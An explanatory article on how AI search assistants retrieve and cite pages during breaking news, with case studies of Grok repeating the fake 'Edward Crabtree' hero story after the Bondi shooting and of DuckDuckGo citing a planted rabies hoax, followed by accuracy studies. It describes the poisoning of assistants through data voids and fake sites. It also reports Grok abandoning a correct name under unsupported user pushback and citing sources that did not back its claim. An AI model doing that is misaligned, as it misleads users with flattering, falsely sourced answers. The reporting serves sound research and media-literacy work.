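# How AI search assistants cite AI-written content farms during breaking news

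## How an assistant answers a question about an event hours old

A search assistant is an AI chatbot or AI search summary that looks up web pages and writes an answer from them, usually with links. ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok and Google's AI Overviews all work this way. They need to search because the language model inside each of them learned from text that ends at some date and has no information about anything later. This hardly matters for a question about photosynthesis, but when the question is about a shooting or an earthquake a few hours old, the model has almost nothing of its own to compare the pages with, so the answer depends on whatever people have put online so far.

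Some of the pages an assistant finds come from AI content farms, which are sites that publish mostly AI-written articles in the style of news, without significant human oversight and without telling readers. Others come from people who want to steer the answer. The assistant can base a confident answer on either kind, and the person who asked mostly can't see how the page came to be used.

### From the question to the answer

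Search assistants use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the system fetches documents relevant to a question and a language model answers from them. In a hypothetical case, a gunman opens fire at eleven in the morning in a town of a few hundred people. At one o'clock, someone asks an assistant who the gunman was and why he did it.

The assistant first decides whether to search the web. OpenAI tells developers that its models can make this choice based on the prompt. A model that doesn't search can only admit ignorance or guess. Usually it searches. Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, put 120 questions to ten AI search platforms, and the share that triggered a web search with citations ranged from about 81% on Google's AI search to 100% on Grok and Perplexity.

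Next, the assistant usually rewrites the user's question before sending it to a search engine. According to OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, a question about the latest drugs that target a protein called CCR8 might become the query "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025". After reading the first results, ChatGPT may send narrower queries, such as one for a single compound. Google's version, called query fan-out, generates several related queries at once, so a question about a weedy lawn also produces searches for herbicides and for ways to prevent weeds.

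For the shooting, the queries would probably pair the town's name with words like "suspect" and "motive". A broad query about the shooting will find the first news reports, but a query about the motive, two hours in, will mostly find guesses, which gives poor sources an opening. If a user has seen a rumour on social media and asks whether the gunman belonged to a certain group, the search will include the rumour's wording.

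The queries then go to an index, either the company's own or a search partner's, which returns candidate pages. Google's AI features draw on its ordinary Search index and ranking systems, and a page is technically eligible if, roughly, Google has indexed it and can show it with a snippet. OpenAI asks site owners to allow its crawler. Anyone with a new website can meet these conditions in an afternoon. Google's spam rules forbid pages made in bulk to manipulate rankings, but a person or system has to recognise them first.

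Most of the sorting happens during ranking. Liu and colleagues describe a typical pipeline in which a reranker, a second scoring stage, grades the candidates for relevance and credibility. OpenAI discloses only that ChatGPT ranks results by "multiple factors" meant to surface relevant, reliable information. A two-hour-old story has had little time to collect links or corrections, so a ranking system has to rely on existing information about the site. If there is none, it has little besides the text of the page.

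The model then opens some of the pages and reads passages from them, up to a limit. Developers who use OpenAI's search tool can adjust how much text from the results reaches the model. Accurate reporting is at a disadvantage here because a careful early story contains a line such as "police have not identified a suspect", while a fabricated one supplies a name, an age and a grievance, and so fits the question better. Whether the system favors the fabricated story depends on how much weight it gives the site relative to the passage, which outsiders can only infer from the answers.

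Finally, the model writes its answer and attaches links. OpenAI's search tool returns the text along with the URL, title and position of each cited source. It can also return the full list of pages the model consulted, which is often longer than the list of cited sources.

A page is retrieved if the system fetches it, cited if the answer links to it, and used if the answer repeats its content. An assistant can fetch a content farm's article and ignore it, or take the gunman's supposed name from the article but link only to a newspaper. It can also link to the content farm for something true, such as the time of the attack.

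*Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (Guerra, Jobe and colleagues, 2026) uses slightly different definitions. A source is "cited" if both its link and its content appear in the answer, "used" if only the content appears, and "listed" if only the link appears. The definition matters because someone who counts links will miss falsehoods that appear without one and will count harmless links as failures.

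### Data voids

The problem in the invented town is older than chatbots, and *Data Voids* (Golebiewski and boyd, 2018) described it for ordinary search engines. The report calls a search term a data void when the web holds little or nothing relevant to it, or when what it does hold is "deeply problematic". Michael Golebiewski, who worked on Microsoft's search engine Bing, coined the term.

Golebiewski and boyd's clearest example is Harrold-Oklaunion, a Texas community of roughly 500 people. Few people searched for it, and in early 2018 a search brought up mainly automatically generated pages, such as those weather services and business directories create for every town in the country. They judged that one new page with a little search engine optimization could reach the first page of results. Few searchers look further; on Bing, fewer than 3% of queries led to the second page.

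In the 2019 edition of the report, Golebiewski and boyd sort data voids into five types:

- Breaking news: searches for a name or place suddenly spike, and manipulators fill the results before legitimate reporting does.
- Strategic new terms: manipulators invent a phrase, build up pages around it, and then push it into the mainstream, as conspiracy theorists did with "crisis actor", their label for survivors of mass shootings.
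- Outdated terms: writers stop using a term before searchers do, which leaves an opening for anyone who publishes something fresh on it.
- Fragmented concepts: different words for the same matter lead to separate clusters of pages, so that "Vatican sexual abuse" and "Vatican pedophiles" once returned different political worlds.
- Problematic queries: a loaded question such as "did the Holocaust happen?" keeps returning bad results until someone publishes good material that answers it.

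The breaking-news type applies to an event hours old, and their example is Sutherland Springs, a small Texas town where a gunman attacked a Baptist church on 5 November 2017. In the talk *The Fragmentation of Truth*, boyd (2019) reported that, as far as Google and Bing records could show, nobody had searched for the town in the two years before the attack. The first people to look it up got property listings and census data. As queries spiked, Google had nothing recent to show, so it turned to Twitter and Reddit for fresher material.

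Far-right activists had anticipated this. They posted on both sites to link first the town, and soon the gunman's name, to "Antifa", a loose label for militant left-wing anti-fascists. They also used fake accounts to ask journalists leading questions. Within hours they had influenced the first page of search results and pushed "Antifa" into the search suggestions.

Then a journalist noticed the campaign and wrote an article about it for Newsweek, which boyd considers thoughtful. Its headline was "'Antifa' Responsible for Sutherland Springs Murders, According to Far-Right Media". Google cut headlines to fit its boxes, so for the first 72 hours, people who searched for the shooting saw a news result that ended at "Murders", without the qualifier "According to Far-Right Media". Nieman Lab's *Watch your language* (2019) points out that even the full headline repeated the claim without correcting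 it. A language model that condenses a dozen pages into three sentences can drop a qualifier in the same way.

In *Filling the Data Void*, EC, Copeland and colleagues (2020) tested this idea of a void by plotting Google search interest in several such terms against news coverage and Wikipedia edits. Some mainstream coverage always appeared before searches peaked. Breaking-news desks told them that a first story can appear perhaps 20 minutes after an event. They concluded that a breaking event produces a mixture of good information and garbage more than an absence of good information. They could not see which results searchers got, so the timelines show only what was available to find.

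Early stories about a shooting establish that it took place but leave out names and motives until the authorities confirm them. After the Sutherland Springs shooting, a local paper and a few blogs addressed the Antifa rumour fairly quickly, but the Washington Post and FactCheck.org corrected it only hours or days after searches had died down. People could find reliable answers to "was there a shooting?" almost at once, but had to wait much longer for reliable answers to "who did it, and why?" Because the lack of reliable information depends on the question, an assistant that breaks one question into several narrow queries will run into it even when the event as a whole is well covered.

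### Why the first hours are the worst

The first alerts about an event say little more than that something has happened in a certain place, and people search for the rest. Reporters have to confirm details before publishing them, so people who make details up can publish first. Confirmed details therefore arrive after searches surge, and search engines can't remove that delay by ranking pages better. Google acknowledges that in breaking news "the information that's published first may not be the most reliable".

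A preference for fresh pages makes matters worse, though it is sensible in itself, since last year's page about a town is useless on the afternoon of a shooting there. Google says it matches searches on current events with relevant, high-quality, fresh content. But in the first hours, freshness favours whoever publishes fastest, and signs of quality take time to build up. Nieman Lab describes a 2004 contest in which search consultants competed to rank first on Google for "nigritude ultramarine", a phrase that had never appeared on the web. A well-known blogger beat them all with a single post because readers chose to link to it, which they had weeks to do.

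Publishing quickly also used to take more work. The Sutherland Springs campaign needed many people typing, but a content farm can now use AI to turn a news alert into a full-length article, with a headline and byline, in about the time a reporter takes to make one phone call.

### What a list of results shows and an answer does not

In 2017 a searcher at least saw a page of links. Guerra and colleagues argue that readers can tell something is off when those links are an odd mix of blogs and fringe forums, with no reputable outlet among them. In their own test of AI answers, the pages they planted got into 31% of answers across all five kinds of void. An assistant's fluent paragraph with two or three citations looks much the same whether it drew on forty good pages or two bad ones. As Liu and colleagues describe it, the platform now selects the sources before the user sees any of them. Google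 also built a notice for results pages that appears when the results are changing quickly and suggests that reliable sources may need more time.

The difference from a list of search results is easy to overstate. EC and colleagues cite research showing that most people skim results and assume that whatever ranks high is credible, so many searchers missed the old warnings. Unlike a list of links, an assistant can also write that nobody has confirmed the name yet. Its answer still includes links, and OpenAI advises users to open them and check when the source was published, though a tidy answer gives readers less reason to do so.

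### AI-written, false, and propaganda

Debates about content farms tend to conflate three separate properties of a page: whether it is AI-written, whether it is false, and whether it is propaganda. The first concerns how the text was produced, the second whether it is accurate, and the third whose purposes it serves. If a content farm uses AI to rewrite a police statement accurately, the page is AI-written but true. The posts that blamed Antifa for the Sutherland Springs shooting were false propaganda written by people. Propaganda can also consist of carefully chosen true stories.

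Whether a site counts as an AI content farm depends on oversight and disclosure. A newspaper that uses software to draft its earnings reports is not a farm if an editor checks them and the paper tells its readers. The typical farm exists to earn advertising money, not to promote a viewpoint. Nobody checks its output, so its errors are invented details or rumours that the software restated as fact. A citation to a farm is therefore weak evidence even when the sentence it supports is true, because nobody takes responsibility for the page.

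Some sites have all three properties. *AI and Data Voids* (Sadeghi, 2025) describes the "Boston Times" and the "Flagstaff Post", Russian propaganda fronts that look like American local papers and run partly on AI. Other propaganda sites only republish state media. The distinction matters to an assistant's developers because a filter for machine-written text will miss lies written by people, and a list of known propaganda outlets will miss a content farm set up that morning for ad revenue.

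Much of the public evidence on chatbots and bad news sources comes from NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites for reliability and sells its data, including to AI firms. Its methods and commercial interests therefore both matter. Its analysts keep a proprietary database of false claims in circulation. As of mid-2025, they tested the leading chatbots on some of these claims every month, posing as users such as a voter or a worried parent, and recorded how often the chatbots repeated them.

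NewsGuard also markets a product to the firms it tests. In the article that reports the audit results, Sadeghi argues that AI developers need tailored tools against foreign influence operations, then presents NewsGuard's FAILSafe, which supplies developers with debunked claims and tracks the websites that spread them. Worse audit results therefore strengthen NewsGuard's sales pitch. The audits are still useful, because few others check chatbots against known falsehoods every month.

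In NewsGuard's first audit, in July 2024, ten chatbots repeated claims from a Russian operation called Storm-1516 in 31.75% of responses. NewsGuard chose those claims because they were false and spreading, so the figure measures how chatbots handle known disinformation when someone asks about it. The share of ordinary news questions that get a false answer is presumably a good deal lower.

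## The Bondi Beach shooting and a news site registered the same day

On the evening of Sunday 14 December 2025, two gunmen fired on a Hanukkah celebration at Bondi Beach in Sydney and killed 15 people. A bystander, Ahmed al Ahmed, came up behind one of the gunmen and wrestled his gun away. Video of this spread before any news outlet had Ahmed's name. That night, a website that looked like a newspaper credited the act to "Edward Crabtree", who doesn't exist. Grok, the assistant that Elon Musk's company xAI runs inside the social network X, then repeated the name to people who asked.

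Grok answers many questions publicly in replies to X posts, so journalists could work out the order of events almost to the minute, but they couldn't see what Grok had fetched before it answered.

### The night in order

All times are Sydney time, and those after midnight come from Startup Daily.

- 6.40pm: The gunmen open fire, according to a police statement that Atkinson (2025), in *Website spreads falsehoods about Bondi Beach hero's identity*, cites for the news agency AAP.
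- About 6.45pm: Ahmed disarms one of them. Footage is circulating on X roughly an hour later. Both times are estimates from Indicator's *How the Crabtree conspiracy played out on X's Community Notes*.
- Before 9.46pm: Someone registers the domain thedailyaus.world. Most fact-checkers give only the date, but DW's *Fact check* (2025) puts the registration "just hours after the attack".
- 9.46pm: The Crabtree article is on X by now, according to Startup Daily's *How AI played a central role in spreading misinformation* (2025), which carries reporting by the Australian news site Crikey.
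- About 11pm: The television network 7News has named Ahmed, and experts have called the site a fake, according to Indicator.
- 11.41pm: The live blog by Corstorphan and Johns (2025), *Bondi shooting as it happened*, adds an entry on the hero's identity. The blog's clock reads 8.41pm, but it appears to run on Perth time, three hours behind. On Sydney time its first entry would come two hours before the attack.
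- 12.20am on Monday: Nathan Ruser, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, posts on X that the Crabtree story is AI-generated disinformation.
- 12.25am: Grok posts its first known reply naming Crabtree.
- The next few hours: Grok gives Crabtree's name to several users for about an hour, then offers both names, then describes the story as "AI-generated fake news" from a newly created website.
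- 4am: Grok names Crabtree again.

The article carried the byline "Rebecca Chen" and took the form of an exclusive interview from Crabtree's hospital bed. In the article, Crabtree was a 43-year-old IT professional out for a weekend walk, and the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, had visited him to praise his courage. Ahmed is also 43, which is odd because 7News seems to have named him only after the article was on X. The matching age may be a coincidence, or someone may have edited the page later. Fact-checkers recorded two different headlines for the article.

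Many of the posts that spread the story showed a screenshot of the article. Full Fact's *Man who tackled Bondi Beach suspect misidentified online* mentions one that X users had reposted more than 2,000 times. DW found another, with over 80,000 views, that described Crabtree as a father of two with a fruit shop, details that belong to Ahmed. The false name suited people who didn't want the hero to be a Muslim immigrant, and some of them asked Grok to support it. One user replied to a popular post about Ahmed that the man's name was really Crabtree, then added, "@grok who's edward crabtree?" Crikey's reporter doubted that Grok's answers spread widely, since most people seemed to want support for what they already believed.

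### When the right name came out

For about three hours after the video appeared, readers could not look up the man's name. Corstorphan and Johns posted the footage at 8.41pm and called him only a civilian. By 8.49pm they had a police death toll, so the event itself had plenty of coverage and the gap was limited to his identity. The hoax appeared during those three hours, more than an hour before the time Indicator gives for the 7News report.

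Grok's known errors came later. At 12.25am the right name had been public for nearly an hour and a half, though on limited evidence. Renouf (2025) reports in *Bondi hero who disarmed gunman identified as local father Ahmed al Ahmed* that 7News had spoken to Ahmed's cousin, Mustafa, outside the hospital. Duster (2025), writing for the American broadcaster NPR, reported the name but cautioned that NPR had not verified it. Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke, later confirmed it at a press conference. A careful answer at 12.25am would have given Ahmed's name and attributed it to his family, since a television network quoting a relative was clearly a better source than an unknown site.

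In some threads Grok first gave the right name, then changed its answer. Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, describes one in which a user asked for the hero's real name and Grok replied that it was Ahmed. A second user then pasted in the contents of the fake article, and Grok switched to Crabtree. *How Grok and Social Media Fueled Misinformation After the Bondi Beach Attack* (Boufous, 2025) reproduces a similar exchange. Grok described Ahmed as the owner of a fruit shop in Sutherland and named ABC News among its sources. A user objected that the name was Crabtree and that the ABC was pushing an agenda. Grok then named Crabtree, although the user had offered no evidence.

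In these threads, at least, Grok had conflicting sources and chose the wrong one. But a search for "Edward Crabtree" differs from a search for the man who took the gun. Nobody had written about a Crabtree at Bondi before that evening, so a search for the name would have found the hoax, the posts that repeated it and perhaps a few early debunks. Golebiewski and boyd describe a similar pattern with strategic new terms, where the people who invent a phrase also supply the pages about it. A data void can therefore persist around an invented name after reporters have identified the real person.

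### How the claim reached Grok

Grok's answers contain material from the fake site's article, such as the prime minister's hospital visit, but the article's content could have got into an answer without any search result. In the thread that Information Age describes, a user introduced the article's content. Swan (2025), in *Fake Hero, Wrong Suspect*, a report for the Sydney Morning Herald, writes that Grok cited a fabricated news article. This is close to the simplest account of the case, that a search engine ranked the fake site highly and Grok treated its article as true.

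That answer also gave the toll as 4 dead and 11 injured. Police had confirmed ten deaths, including one of the gunmen, hours before Grok started naming Crabtree. Checking the pasted story against any current report would have revealed the mismatch.

Grok's account of its sources doesn't help much. In the exchange Boufous reproduces, it attributed the name to The Daily Aus and to X posts it described as corrections, naming Bill Ackman as someone who had posted one. The Daily Aus is a real youth news outlet whose name the fake site's address imitated. After readers alerted it, the outlet disowned the copy in *Fake Daily Aus website spreads Bondi attack disinformation*. Ackman, a hedge fund manager, had posted that he had been told the Crabtree reports were false, according to the Australian Financial Review's *The 5 fake Bondi attack stories spread by AI and social media* (2025). If Grok meant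 that post, it cited a correction as confirmation. Either way, Grok treated X posts as evidence, and a post by a well-known person can carry more weight than a day-old website.

Schenk (2025), in *FAKE Site Said IT Professional 'Edward Crabtree' Disarmed Bondi Beach Shooter*, searched Google News for Crabtree's name together with "Bondi" and found only fact-checks, stories that mentioned Ahmed and a report about Grok's mistake. This is weak evidence of what a search would have returned at midnight, because Schenk's article dates from after the first debunks and Grok does not use the Google News index.

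Grok's replies about the attack never linked to a source, according to Startup Daily, and the user who prompted the first known Crabtree answer has deleted the post. Grok used the article's content, but nobody outside xAI can say whether it retrieved the page. In the surviving threads, Grok seems more likely to have got the content from posts, and experimenters who set up new sites have had trouble getting assistants to cite them. The first answer, at 12.25am, could have come from either the page or posts.

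### What an automated check could have caught

Fact-checkers quickly recognised the site as fake once they looked at it. The domain's public record gave 14 December as the registration date and listed a privacy service in Reykjavik instead of the owner. EBU Spotlight's *The Bondi Beach terror attack* reports that Marie-Laure Mathot of the Belgian broadcaster RTBF noticed Rebecca Chen's byline photo changing with every refresh. Schenk saw the same happen to the thumbnails beside the story. The site had one other article, about an invented global carbon target, and its remaining headlines linked either to that article or to nothing. The Crabtree story put the attack at 2.47pm on Saturday, more than a day before it happened, and placed Karen Webb at a press conference as police commissioner, a job she had already left.

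The registration date is the easiest of these to automate, because the record exists as soon as the domain does and a program could have read it within seconds of the first post. A crawler could also have counted the articles, followed the dead links and compared the address with those of established outlets, which would have turned up thedailyaus.com.au. None of these checks depends on knowing who disarmed the gunman, so they would have worked at 9.46pm, when there was no reliable name to compare with. A site that is hours old, with two articles and an exclusive interview, shouldn't be enough to support an answer by itself. Its age alone doesn't prove that it is fake, since a relief fund may register a domain the day after a disaster.

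The wrong day would have taken a language model to spot, but not a clever one, because every report of the shooting had it on Sunday evening. The other signs are less useful to a machine:

- Honest sites rotate their pictures too, so a script that reloads pages and compares images would raise many false alarms.
- Crikey ran the text through two AI detectors and both rated it as likely machine-written, but plenty of accurate text would get the same rating.
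- A model with old training data would make the same mistake about Webb. That may be how the error got into the article, and a checker built on a similar model could easily miss it.

All of these checks also need a page to examine, so they can't be run when a user pastes the story into a reply or posts a screenshot of it. To catch the Crabtree story there, Grok would have had to trace it back to its original site or give an anonymous user's assertion much less weight than a news report. People on X were tracing the story by hand. More than 11% of all the Community Notes (corrections that X users propose for one another's posts) written on the day of the attack were about Ahmed.

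Whether thedailyaus.world counts as an AI content farm is arguable. AI probably wrote the text and nobody disclosed it, but the site published almost nothing, and nobody has established who ran it or why. The site was cheap to make. Crikey's reporter spent five minutes setting up a commercial chatbot to pick a news event, invent a contrary account and generate a news site about it. Buying a domain and some social media accounts would have cost a few dollars more.

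### Other errors, other assistants and xAI's reply

Grok made several mistakes that night that had nothing to do with the fake site, and a filter for suspicious domains would not have prevented them. It described the real video of Ahmed as an old clip of a man climbing a palm tree. It misidentified him in a photo as an Israeli hostage, and AFP's *Grok spews misinformation about deadly Australia shooting* (2025) notes that it cited credible media such as CNN for this. It also mistook footage of the attack for footage of a cyclone.

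The reporting includes almost nothing about how ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity or other assistants answered the same question, so it doesn't show whether they got it right. Swan quotes the journalist Ben Collins, who wrote that "AI agents and slop aggregation sites" had picked the story up, but Collins named none of them. The gap may exist only because Grok posts its replies in public, where reporters can see them, while the others answer in private chats.

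xAI has not filled in the missing part of the record. When Information Age, AFP and the Sydney Morning Herald asked the company for comment, each received the same automated reply: "Legacy Media Lies".

### DuckDuckGo and the rabies story

The sources of an error from June 2026 are easier to trace because DuckDuckGo's Search Assist, which writes short answers above the search results, shows its links. It produced an answer that falsely reported the deaths of Donald Trump and his vice president, JD Vance, from rabies. The answer cited a false article on wkna49.com and an ABC News report, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644* (2026). The ABC report was about an Ohio man who had died of rabies and didn't mention Trump.

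The hoax began as a joke on r/poisonai, a Reddit group whose members write nonsense for AI systems to absorb. AdNews' *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* quotes one of the posts, in which Vance dies at 205 and Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, has assured Trump that a bite from Vance would give him superpowers. The WKNA49 site then ran the story as news, and the assistant linked to that article. The fake Bondi article, by contrast, had reached an assistant through posts.

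The simple reading largely holds here, because the system did select, cite and use a false page. DuckDuckGo says on its help pages that Search Assist builds its answers from the sources it cites and links to only one or two of them. With so few sources, one bad page can supply the whole claim. The answer also linked to ABC, a respectable source that didn't support the claim.

The rabies answer was not a breaking-news failure in the same sense. It gave 7 June as the date of Trump's death, but the database dates the incident to 25 June, after more than two weeks of news about a living president. Few reporters would write an article saying that a president has not died of rabies, so a search on those words could find little but the hoax. DuckDuckGo corrected the answer, said Search Assist had been "deliberately tricked" and promised updates.

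## Tests of assistants on same-day news

The Crabtree and rabies answers made the news because they were so wrong. Correct answers go unreported, so single incidents are a poor guide to how often assistants fail on fresh news. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) measured this over fourteen days in February 2026. The better chatbots were right more than nine times out of ten under favourable conditions, but their accuracy fell a long way when the conditions changed.

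### Fourteen days of BBC questions

Each day, Suzgun and colleagues took the top fifteen stories from each of six regional BBC News services, which publish in English (for the US and Canada), French (for Africa), Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish. Google's Gemini 3 Flash then wrote 25 multiple-choice questions per service, in that service's language. Each question asked for a detail from one of the stories, such as a figure, a place or a quotation, and offered one right answer and four plausible wrong ones. Six chatbots with web search switched on answered the same questions in mid-afternoon local time. The two weeks of testing produced 2,100 questions and 12,600 answers. The models' training data ended more than a year before the test.

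The table gives the percentage of right answers. The last column comes from a separate test on English questions that contained a mistake.

| Chatbot | All six services | US and Canada | Hindi | Questions with a false premise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.6 | 96.6 | 90.0 | not tested |
| Grok 4 | 95.0 | 96.9 | 86.0 | 70 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7 | 96.0 | 88.0 | 55 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90.4 | 95.7 | 82.0 | 46 |
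| GPT-5 | 85.0 | 88.6 | 75.4 | 19 |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.0 | 74.3 | 54.6 | not tested |

Gemini 3 Flash answered about one in 22 questions incorrectly, and GPT-5 about one in seven. Gemini 3 Flash also wrote the questions, which may have given it a slight advantage. All four companies now have newer models, so the overall pattern is more important than the ranking.

Every model did worst in Hindi, where the average was 79%, against 89% to 91% for the other five services. Part of the gap comes from the BBC's Hindi service running more local, transport and education stories, which were harder in every language. But Hindi also trailed when Suzgun and colleagues compared only education stories. The models wrote fluent Hindi but had trouble finding Hindi pages. All the queries came from servers in the United States, which may have tilted the search results towards English.

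Multiple-choice questions inflate a chatbot's score, because a model that has found half the answer can rule out some of the options. On one further day, 6 April, Suzgun and colleagues asked the questions both with and without the options. Accuracy was 87% with them and about 71% without. The drop was smallest for Gemini 3 Pro, at 11 points, and largest for GPT-4o mini, at 22. However, the AI models that graded the free answers marked "I could not find" as wrong, so the remaining 29% includes both false answers and admissions that the model found no answer.

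The test also excludes the situation in Sydney by design. Every question came from an article the BBC had already published, so the set could not include questions that nobody could answer yet. Some questions weren't about new events, such as how many viewers the teen drama *Dawson's Creek* had averaged, or the size of a land grant in Florida in 1813. With search switched off, the models got between 51% and 61% of the English questions right, when guessing would have given 20%. The 90% figure is therefore best read as the accuracy of a good assistant once a major outlet has covered the story.

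### The wrong page, read correctly

Suzgun and colleagues had three AI models sort the 1,497 wrong answers by cause. In 38.8% of them, the chatbot had found nothing relevant enough. In another 32.7%, it had answered from a page on the right topic but with different details. Only 3.3% came from misreading the right page. The three models all agreed on just over half the cases, so these shares are rough, but retrieval errors would still outnumber reading errors even if many cases were misclassified.

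Most of the published examples are mundane. BBC Hindi had reported that 7% of the world's merchant sailors are Indian, but GPT-5 answered 10%, based on a shipping site. BBC Arabic had reported that the authorities evacuated about 180,000 people from a flooded Moroccan city, but GPT-5 relied on pages that gave 50,000, probably from earlier in the floods. After a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, GPT-5 said five children were killed, linking to People magazine; the BBC had reported six. None of the published examples is a question about a gunman's name or motive.

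In these cases the page was out of date or about something slightly different, and nobody had planted it. But the mechanism would work just as well for a planted page, because a model that rarely misreads its sources will usually repeat a fabricated article's claims accurately too.

Claude's mistake about the budget of a Canadian television show, *Heated Rivalry*, is a small example of an assistant choosing a weaker source over stronger ones. The BBC had reported a budget of less than C$5 million per episode, which it converted to US$3.6 million. Claude found two sources with the right Canadian figure and a third, the Harvard Independent, that gave "about $3.6 million". It answered C$3.6 million and explained that this was the most specific figure. The Crabtree article was also more specific than the early reports from Bondi.

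### When the question is wrong

People often ask about news they half remember. Over four days, Suzgun and colleagues changed one fact in each of 100 English questions and put the questions to four of the models. They added a sixth option for when no other answer was right. One question was about the six survivors of an avalanche near Lake Tahoe, but the description in the BBC article was of the nine people who died.

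On the unaltered questions, these four models scored between 88% and 96%. On the altered ones, Grok 4 fell to 70% and GPT-5 to 19%, barely above chance. GPT-5 accepted the false premise 64% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro flagged 80% of the false premises and Claude 78%, but both often chose a wrong option even after flagging the mistake. Grok flagged only 59% but scored highest, because its searches often turned up the right facts.

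Some of these items are close to trick questions. One credited the Heritage Foundation with a 53% figure that the BBC had attributed to the Center for Progressive Reform. A chatbot that answered 53% got the number right but the organisation wrong, a less serious error than inventing a hero. Suzgun and colleagues call their results suggestive because they altered questions in only one way, in one language, over four days.

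Even so, the weakness looks like the one in the Bondi threads. Grok did best of the four assistants only two months later, but in the test it got a single question through xAI's developer interface, with no other users arguing with it.

### What the chatbots cited

Suzgun and colleagues told the models to cite their sources, and most did. Gemini 3 Flash linked to at least one page in 98% of its answers and Gemini 3 Pro in 85%. Across the six models, linking more often was not associated with higher accuracy, and GPT-5, which linked in almost every answer, ranked fifth in accuracy.

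Few of the links led to the BBC, although every question had come from there. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today’s Headlines Through AI* (2026), a summary by two of the researchers, reports that Grok included a BBC link in 28.5% of its answers, the two Gemini models in 4% to 7%, GPT-5 in 0.2%, and Claude and GPT-4o mini in none. The BBC restricts AI companies' crawlers and has threatened legal action against firms that copy its articles without permission. Companies that comply will cite the BBC less, however good their search is. Claude and GPT-5 still reached 90% and 85% accuracy, so they mostly found the facts elsewhere.

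When a publisher blocks assistants, they have to get its story from sites that have repeated it. Often that is another newspaper or Wikipedia, but it could also be a content farm that has run the BBC's article through a language model. The study can't show how often this happens, because Suzgun and colleagues counted the most-cited sites but didn't rate their reliability. English Wikipedia was the top source even for Hindi questions, with only 3.1% of the citations, so most citations went to a long tail of other sites, which is where any content farms would be. The researchers have released their data, so others could check, though Gemini's links would be hard to trace because Google's developer interface returned redirect addresses that hide the destination from automated analysis.

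### Before and after a fact check

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, has been testing assistants on false stories, whereas the BBC's questions were about true ones. Since February 2026, its reporters have written a neutral question about each claim they were checking and put it to ChatGPT, Grok and several Gemini models just before publishing the fact-check, then again afterward. They found 39 major errors in the first five months.

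The list has 39 entries, and one entry can cover several chatbots. Of the 39, 32 concern a picture or a video. Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini 2.5 Pro all accepted an AI-generated picture of a Ryanair plane window as real. Grok and ChatGPT said a fire near Glasgow Central Station was in Tel Aviv. A chatbot can make that kind of mistake without reading any bad news sites, so most of the list has little bearing on content farms.

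Grok appears in 26 of the 39 entries on Full Fact's list, although Grok 4 came second in the BBC test with 95%. Full Fact chose claims because they were circulating and dubious, so Grok was likely to do worse on them. Still, the contrast suggests that a high score on properly reported stories is a weak predictor of how a chatbot will handle a hoax. The list can't be used to calculate an error rate because Full Fact doesn't say how many questions it asked.

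One entry does involve fake news sites. A reporter asked whether Prince William had challenged Sadiq Khan, the mayor of London, over the city's priorities. Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered that there were no such reports. It then falsely added that King Charles had intervened in London's affairs and expressed concern about Khan's policies, drawing on and linking to fake news articles of the sort Full Fact often debunks. An auditor who checked only the answer to the reporter's question would have marked the response correct.

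In the second round of questions, after the fact checks had appeared, every chatbot that had been wrong about the Ryanair picture answered correctly, as did those that had mistaken a Green Party campaign video for an election celebration. Grok and one Gemini model cited Full Fact's articles when they corrected other claims, including the false claim that the commentator Katie Hopkins had confronted Muslim MPs in the House of Commons.

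Not all the answers improved. Two Gemini models still accepted as real an AI-generated image of Earth said to be from the Artemis II moon mission. Grok stopped repeating a false quotation attributed to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but then denied that he was the mayor.

The trial had no comparison group of claims without a fact check, so some answers might have improved anyway. Chatbots' answers also vary from one attempt to the next. Full Fact staff asked leading chatbots the same 22 civic questions every day for ten weeks for *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, and in a handful of cases the answers were clearly inconsistent. Several corrected answers in the trial cited the fact checks, which is better evidence that fact checks help, because it means the system had found the new page and used it. For a hoax with no other coverage, one good article may be enough to correct the answers,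 though only after the first people have asked.

### Google's and OpenAI's objections

Google objected that Full Fact had used out-of-date Gemini models through a developer channel that doesn't represent how most people use AI. Google retested the claims on the Gemini website and reported that the answers "consistently debunked" them. OpenAI also objected to the use of a developer interface, and said the prompts contained links to social media posts instead of the underlying images and videos, which it considered important to the results. X didn't respond.

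Google is right that Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro belonged to an older generation, and 2.5 Flash was the one that linked to the fake articles. But the third model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, belonged to the current generation and appears in nine of the 39 entries. Google also ran its retest after Full Fact had contacted the company. By then the fact checks were online for Gemini to find, so the retest doesn't show what the website would have answered on the day the claim was spreading.

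OpenAI's point about links is the stronger one. Asked about a picture of a supposed rally in Wigan, ChatGPT called it a car boot sale and Gemini 3.1 Pro called it the back of a bus. These answers look like guesses by systems that never saw the picture. If so, the image errors are a poor measure of how well the models recognise fakes. That doesn't excuse the answers, because real users also paste links, and a chatbot that can't open a post can tell them so.

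Suzgun and colleagues also used developer interfaces for all six chatbots, so the same complaint applies to their study. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether the consumer apps do better or worse. The type of product does seem to matter. In Huo's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), chatbots mostly debunked the falsehoods, while AI summaries above search results did worse.

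### Consumer apps, a month of headlines and an older test

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC tested the free consumer versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity for the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). In May and June 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions to the assistants. Their journalists rated 2,709 answers and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them.

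That sounds far worse than the BBC-based test of 2026, but much of the difference comes from what the journalists counted. The most common sourcing problem, found in 31% of answers, was a claim with no link or with a link that didn't support it. Gemini accounted for much of this, with serious sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, compared with 24% or less for the other assistants. Significant accuracy problems affected 20% of answers, which is closer to the free-response results from 2026. The assistants almost never declined to answer.

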